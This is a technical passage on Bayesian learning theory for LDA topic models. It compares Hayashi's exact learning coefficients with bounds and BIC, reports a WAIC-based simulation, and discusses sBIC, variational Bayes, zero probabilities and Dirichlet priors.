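| Topics in the model (H) | Exact λ | Upper bound | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 19.5 | 25.5 | 53.5 |
| 12 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 81.5 |

At first, each surplus topic raises λ by 1.5, while the bound rises by 2.5. The bound includes the topic's weights in all five documents, but the reference topic and the other true topic can each offset one pattern of weights. This leaves three conditions, each of which contributes ½.

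λ increases more slowly after eight topics and reaches its maximum of 22.5 at twelve. Adding more topics doesn't change λ, but the multiplicity drops from two at twelve topics to one from thirteen on. The maximum is (M − 1)N/2, half the number of free word probabilities in the five documents. A regular model that estimates each document's word probabilities separately, without topics, has the same coefficient. The bound passes 22.5 at seven topics and keeps growing, as does d/2.

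The model with five topics can produce any word distribution in any document, because each document can have its own topic. It can therefore produce the same distributions as the model without topics, but its coefficient is 15 rather than 22.5 because the priors differ. When the truth needs only two topics, many more combinations of A and B give nearly the same AB, so the five-topic model puts more prior probability near such a truth.

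In a larger corpus the bound can be much closer to the exact value. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 1000 documents, 20 true topics and 50 topics in the model. The exact λ is 124,000, the bound is 124,471 and d/2 is 274,475. Whenever the second row of the theorem applies and r = H0 − 1, the bound is too high by

½(H0 − 1)(H0 − 2) + ½H0(H − H0),

which depends only on the numbers of topics. The bound is therefore nearly exact when both the vocabulary and the number of documents are much larger than the number of topics. With only 100 documents in the same example, the excess is still 471, and the exact λ is 101,950.

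## The numerical test, the choice of the number of topics, and the conditions of the theorem

The exact formula describes a limit, so Hayashi ran a simulation to test how well it fits a finite amount of text. The simulation used a vocabulary of ten words, five documents and two true topics, as in the last table, with 200 words in each document, so n = 1000. For each H from 2 to 5, Hayashi generated 100 such corpora and fitted the model to each.

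Hayashi sampled from the posterior with a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing a topic for each word, given the current A and B, and drawing a new A and B, given those topics. The priors were uniform over the simplices. Hayashi discarded the first 10,000 rounds, kept every twentieth of the next 40,000, and averaged over the kept draws to get the Bayesian prediction. He then computed its generalization error G_n on 200,000 new words from the true distribution.

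Averaging nG_n over the corpora would estimate λ, but G_n varies a lot from one corpus to the next. To reduce this noise, Hayashi added a second quantity, Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates prediction error from the observed words alone:

W_n = T_n + V_n/n.

T_n is the average of −log p* over the observed words. It is too low, because the prediction has already adapted to those words, and V_n/n corrects for this. V_n adds up, over the observed words, the posterior variance of the log-probability that the model gives each word. When a corpus happens to be unrepresentative, G_n is high and W_n − S_n is low by nearly the same amount. Watanabe proved that

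G_n + W_n − S_n = 2λ/n + o_p(1/n),

so every corpus yields an estimate n(G_n + W_n − S_n)/2.

| Topics in the model (H) | Exact λ | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 10.79 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 13.57 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 15 | 14.80 | 1.14 | 0.11 |

For two topics, nG_n alone would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the same precision would have taken about 14 times as many corpora.

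Hayashi notes that every exact value lies within one standard deviation of the estimate. This test is lenient, because the standard deviation measures how much the estimates vary between single corpora, and the standard error of the mean over 100 corpora is only a tenth as large. The estimates for two and three topics are too high by 3.4 and 2.7 standard errors, so these gaps are probably not due to chance. They could be due to finite n, since 1000 words is not many for models with 23 to 65 parameters, or to imperfect sampling from the posterior.

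The gaps are small, though, compared with the distance to the upper bound. The bound is 13, 15.5 and 18 for three, four and five topics, and the estimates fall below it by 8, 19 and 28 standard errors. All four settings belong to the second row of the theorem, so the simulation doesn't test the other rows.

### Choosing the number of topics

Someone who only wants good predictions can compare WAIC across values of H, which doesn't require λ. To find out how many topics the text contains, people usually compare free energies, where λ sets the penalty. BIC uses (d/2) log n for this penalty. In Hayashi's setting, going from two topics to five raises the BIC penalty by 21 log n, or about 145 for n = 1000. With the exact coefficients, the penalty rises by 4.5 log n, or about 31.

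Because BIC's penalty for each topic is so much larger, Hayashi warns that it selects models that are too small. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, report the same bias in simulations of reduced rank regression, even though statisticians normally replace d with the dimension of the set of distributions, which does not count redundant directions. For LDA this replacement would reduce the penalty for the three extra topics to 12 log n, about 83, which is still far above 31.

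*Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically* (2024), a study of ways to choose H, lists a BIC with (M − 1)H parameters, a count that excludes the mixing proportions. It also lists a sparse version that counts only the non-zero word probabilities.

Replacing d/2 with λ isn't straightforward, because λ depends on H0, the number we want to find. Hayashi's theorem gives these values for ten words and five documents:

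| Topics in the model | λ if H0 = 1 | H0 = 2 | H0 = 3 | H0 = 4 | H0 = 5 | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | | | | | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 10.5 | | | | 11.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 12 | 15.5 | | | 18.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 | | 25.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 32.5 |

The coefficient's dependence on the true distribution can be visible in small samples. Drton and Plummer simulated 50 to 100 observations and computed the marginal likelihood of a mixture of two normal distributions. The estimated coefficient was 1.49 when the data came from two components and 0.81 when they came from one, close to the theoretical values of 3/2 and 3/4.

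We can't solve the problem by fitting the five-topic model and reading off H0 from the fit. The fitted topics will almost always be five different ones, even if the text has only two, and this would always select 22.5. Drton and Plummer instead average over the possible values of H0 in what they call the singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC). Let P_H be the maximum likelihood of the model with H topics. If the truth had h topics, the marginal likelihood of this model would be roughly

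L(H, h) = P_H (log n)^(m−1) / n^λ,

with λ and m for that combination of H and h. The score L(H) is a weighted average of these values,

L(H) = Σ_{h≤H} L(H, h) L(h) / Σ_{h≤H} L(h),

where the weight of h is the score of the model with h topics. L(H) is on both sides, but the equations can be solved in order. For one topic, L(1) = L(1, 1). Each later score is then the only positive solution of a quadratic equation, and its logarithm is the sBIC.

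Suppose that n = 1000 and that adding a second topic multiplies the maximum likelihood by R. The table gives L(2, 1) = L(1)R/n² and L(2, 2) = L(1)R/n⁶. The one-topic and two-topic models have equal scores when R/n² + R/n⁶ = 2, so R is about two million and the log-likelihood rises by 14.5. BIC with d/2 would require a rise of 48.4.

Drton and Plummer prove that the sBIC penalty is never larger than the BIC penalty, even when BIC uses the smaller dimension. They also prove, under conditions on the likelihood ratios, that sBIC selects the smallest true model with probability tending to one. BIC has this property in many singular problems too, so the advantages of sBIC are that it performs better in finite samples and stays within a bounded distance of the log marginal likelihood. sBIC can use an upper bound on λ in place of the exact value, so Hayashi and Watanabe's bound already made a version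 of sBIC possible for LDA.

Other methods need no formula. Toru Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) introduces estimators of λ, one of which uses the variance of the log-likelihood under a tempered posterior, where the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. Its error shrinks only like 1/√(log n), and Hayashi notes that the usual Gibbs sampler for LDA has difficulty with tempered posteriors. sBIC needs only maximum likelihoods, but these can be hard to find because fitting algorithms stop at local maxima.

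*Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models* (2022) uses the exact result this way. It compares selection criteria on simulated corpora and computes sBIC with Hayashi's λ and m for every smaller number of topics. Researchers are still working out the coefficients of other models. Drton and colleagues' result for factor analysis is one example, and *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026), on models of how people answer test questions, is another.

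### Bayesian prediction and its substitutes

Using the exact value, the leading term of the MAP error for five topics is more than 2.1 times that of Bayesian prediction, whereas the upper bound used earlier guaranteed only a factor of 1.8. With a uniform prior, MAP estimation is the same as maximum likelihood, so the comparison covers both. In the thesis, Hayashi argues that the reduction in computation doesn't justify such a large increase in error, particularly since point estimates of singular models are unstable and slow to converge.

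Many users fit LDA by variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that treats the parameters and the hidden topics as independent. The resulting variational free energy is never below the exact one. *Analysis of Variational Bayesian Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, by Nakajima, Sato and colleagues, derives its leading term. For uniform priors, two true topics and the five-topic model above, their formula gives a coefficient of 26.5, where the exact λ is 15. The variational free energy is therefore too high by about 11.5 log n, or 79 for 1000 words. Neither coefficient determines the error of variational predictions.

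### Real text and short documents

The theorem holds only if some A and B reproduce the true distribution. Real text doesn't come from a topic model. When no parameter fits the true distribution exactly, the error levels off at the divergence between it and the closest distribution the model can represent, instead of falling to zero. Hayashi defends the assumption by arguing that, with limited data, a sufficiently large model can't be distinguished from one that contains the true distribution, and that choosing a model means comparing such models with smaller ones.

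A more serious restriction for text is that M and N must stay fixed as n grows, so every document keeps getting longer. The error applies only to new words from the same N documents, since B has no mixing proportions for a new document. Collections of text usually grow by adding documents, and Nakajima and colleagues point out that the vocabulary size and the number of documents are often at least as large as the number of words per document.

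The earlier corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1000 documents had λ = 124,000. If each document has 200 words, λ/n is 0.62. With an error that large, the model's probability for the next word is too low by a factor of nearly two on average, whereas the expansion describes errors close to zero. λ/n therefore doesn't reliably predict the error for such a corpus. Hayashi says singular learning theory can't yet handle models whose size grows in proportion to n.

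### Words that never occur

Hayashi assumes that all entries of A0 and B0 are positive, which makes every word possible in every document. A vocabulary of two words and a single document with one topic is enough to see why this matters. Let the true probabilities be (1, 0), so that the text consists of "curry" repeated, and let the model give "rice" the probability a. Then

K = −log(1 − a),

which is about a when a is small, whereas with positive true probabilities K is roughly quadratic in the error.

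Suppose the prior density is proportional to a^(α−1) near zero, as it is for a Dirichlet prior, the standard prior on a simplex. The zeta function is then, up to a constant factor and less important terms,

∫₀¹ a^z a^(α−1) da = 1/(z + α),

so λ = α. We can check this directly. After n words, all of them "curry", the Bayesian probability of "rice" is α/(n + 2α), and the expected error is therefore about α/n.

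The uniform prior (α = 1) gives λ = 1, and α = 0.1 gives λ = 0.1. If both words occurred, λ would be the regular value of ½ for any α. A zero in the true distribution can therefore make prediction harder or easier than the theorem implies, depending on the prior.

The effect can be large when the vocabulary is large. For example, a single topic might have a vocabulary of 10,000 words, of which 9000 never occur. Each absent word contributes α to λ, and the remaining 1000 words together contribute 999/2. With a uniform prior (α = 1), λ is 9499.5, whereas the theorem's formula gives 4999.5. With α = 0.01, λ is 589.5. The sparse BIC in *Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically* leaves out the absent words, which contribute 90 of this total even with such a small α.

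Zeros in A0 or B0 could also matter when every word is possible in every document, because non-negativity may then rule out some of the blends of topics that lower λ.

### Dirichlet priors

The prior can change λ even when all true probabilities are positive. Hayashi's theorem requires a prior density that is positive and bounded at every parameter where the model matches the true distribution. A Dirichlet density is infinite at the edges of the simplex when α is below 1 and zero there when α is above 1. Users often choose a small α because it favours documents with few topics and topics with few words.

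A surplus topic with zero weight lies on such an edge. In the earlier example with one document, K behaved like a²b², where b was the weight of the surplus topic. If b has a density proportional to b^(α−1), the zeta function becomes a multiple of

1/(2z + 1) × 1/(2z + α),

and λ is the smaller of ½ and α/2. A small α therefore lowers λ, because the prior favours weights near zero, where the surplus topic does no harm.

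Giving the surplus topic a weight near zero in all N documents contributes Nα/2 to λ. For ten words, five documents, one true topic and two topics in the model, λ is 6.5 under a uniform prior. If the prior on the mixing proportions has α = 0.1 instead and the prior on the topics stays uniform, λ falls to 4.5 + 0.25 = 4.75. For any α of 0.8 or more, λ is still 6.5, because the documents can share the same mixture of the two topics, and that value doesn't depend on α.

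Hayashi names the general Dirichlet case as an important open problem for LDA. Solving it requires coordinates that simplify K and the prior at the same time. Hayashi made more progress on non-negative matrix factorization with gamma priors, whose densities near zero are proportional to u^(φ_U−1) and v^(φ_V−1) for the entries of the two factors. Each surplus factor adds ½ min{Mφ_U, Nφ_V} to an upper bound on λ, and the bound is exact when the true matrix is zero. With N = 5 and φ_V = 0.1, ½Nφ_V is 0.25, the same as the contribution of the surplus topic above.

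An exact result with a Dirichlet prior exists for a simpler relative of LDA. Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, studied a model with two components in which all the words of an observation come from the same component. If the truth has only one component, all M word probabilities are positive and the mixing weight has a Dirichlet prior, then

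λ = (M − 1)/2 + min{α/2, (M − 1)/4}.

The term α/2 comes from giving one component almost no weight, and (M − 1)/4 comes from making the two components nearly equal. The transition is at α = (M − 1)/2, where the multiplicity is two. The whole data set shares one mixing weight, so the prior contributes α/2, whereas in LDA every document has its own weight for the surplus topic, so the prior contributes Nα/2.

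Variational Bayes also has transitions of this kind. Nakajima and colleagues let the number and length of documents grow while the vocabulary stays fixed. In this limit, variational Bayes removes unnecessary topics if the α of the mixing proportions is below ½, and MAP estimation removes them if α is below 1.
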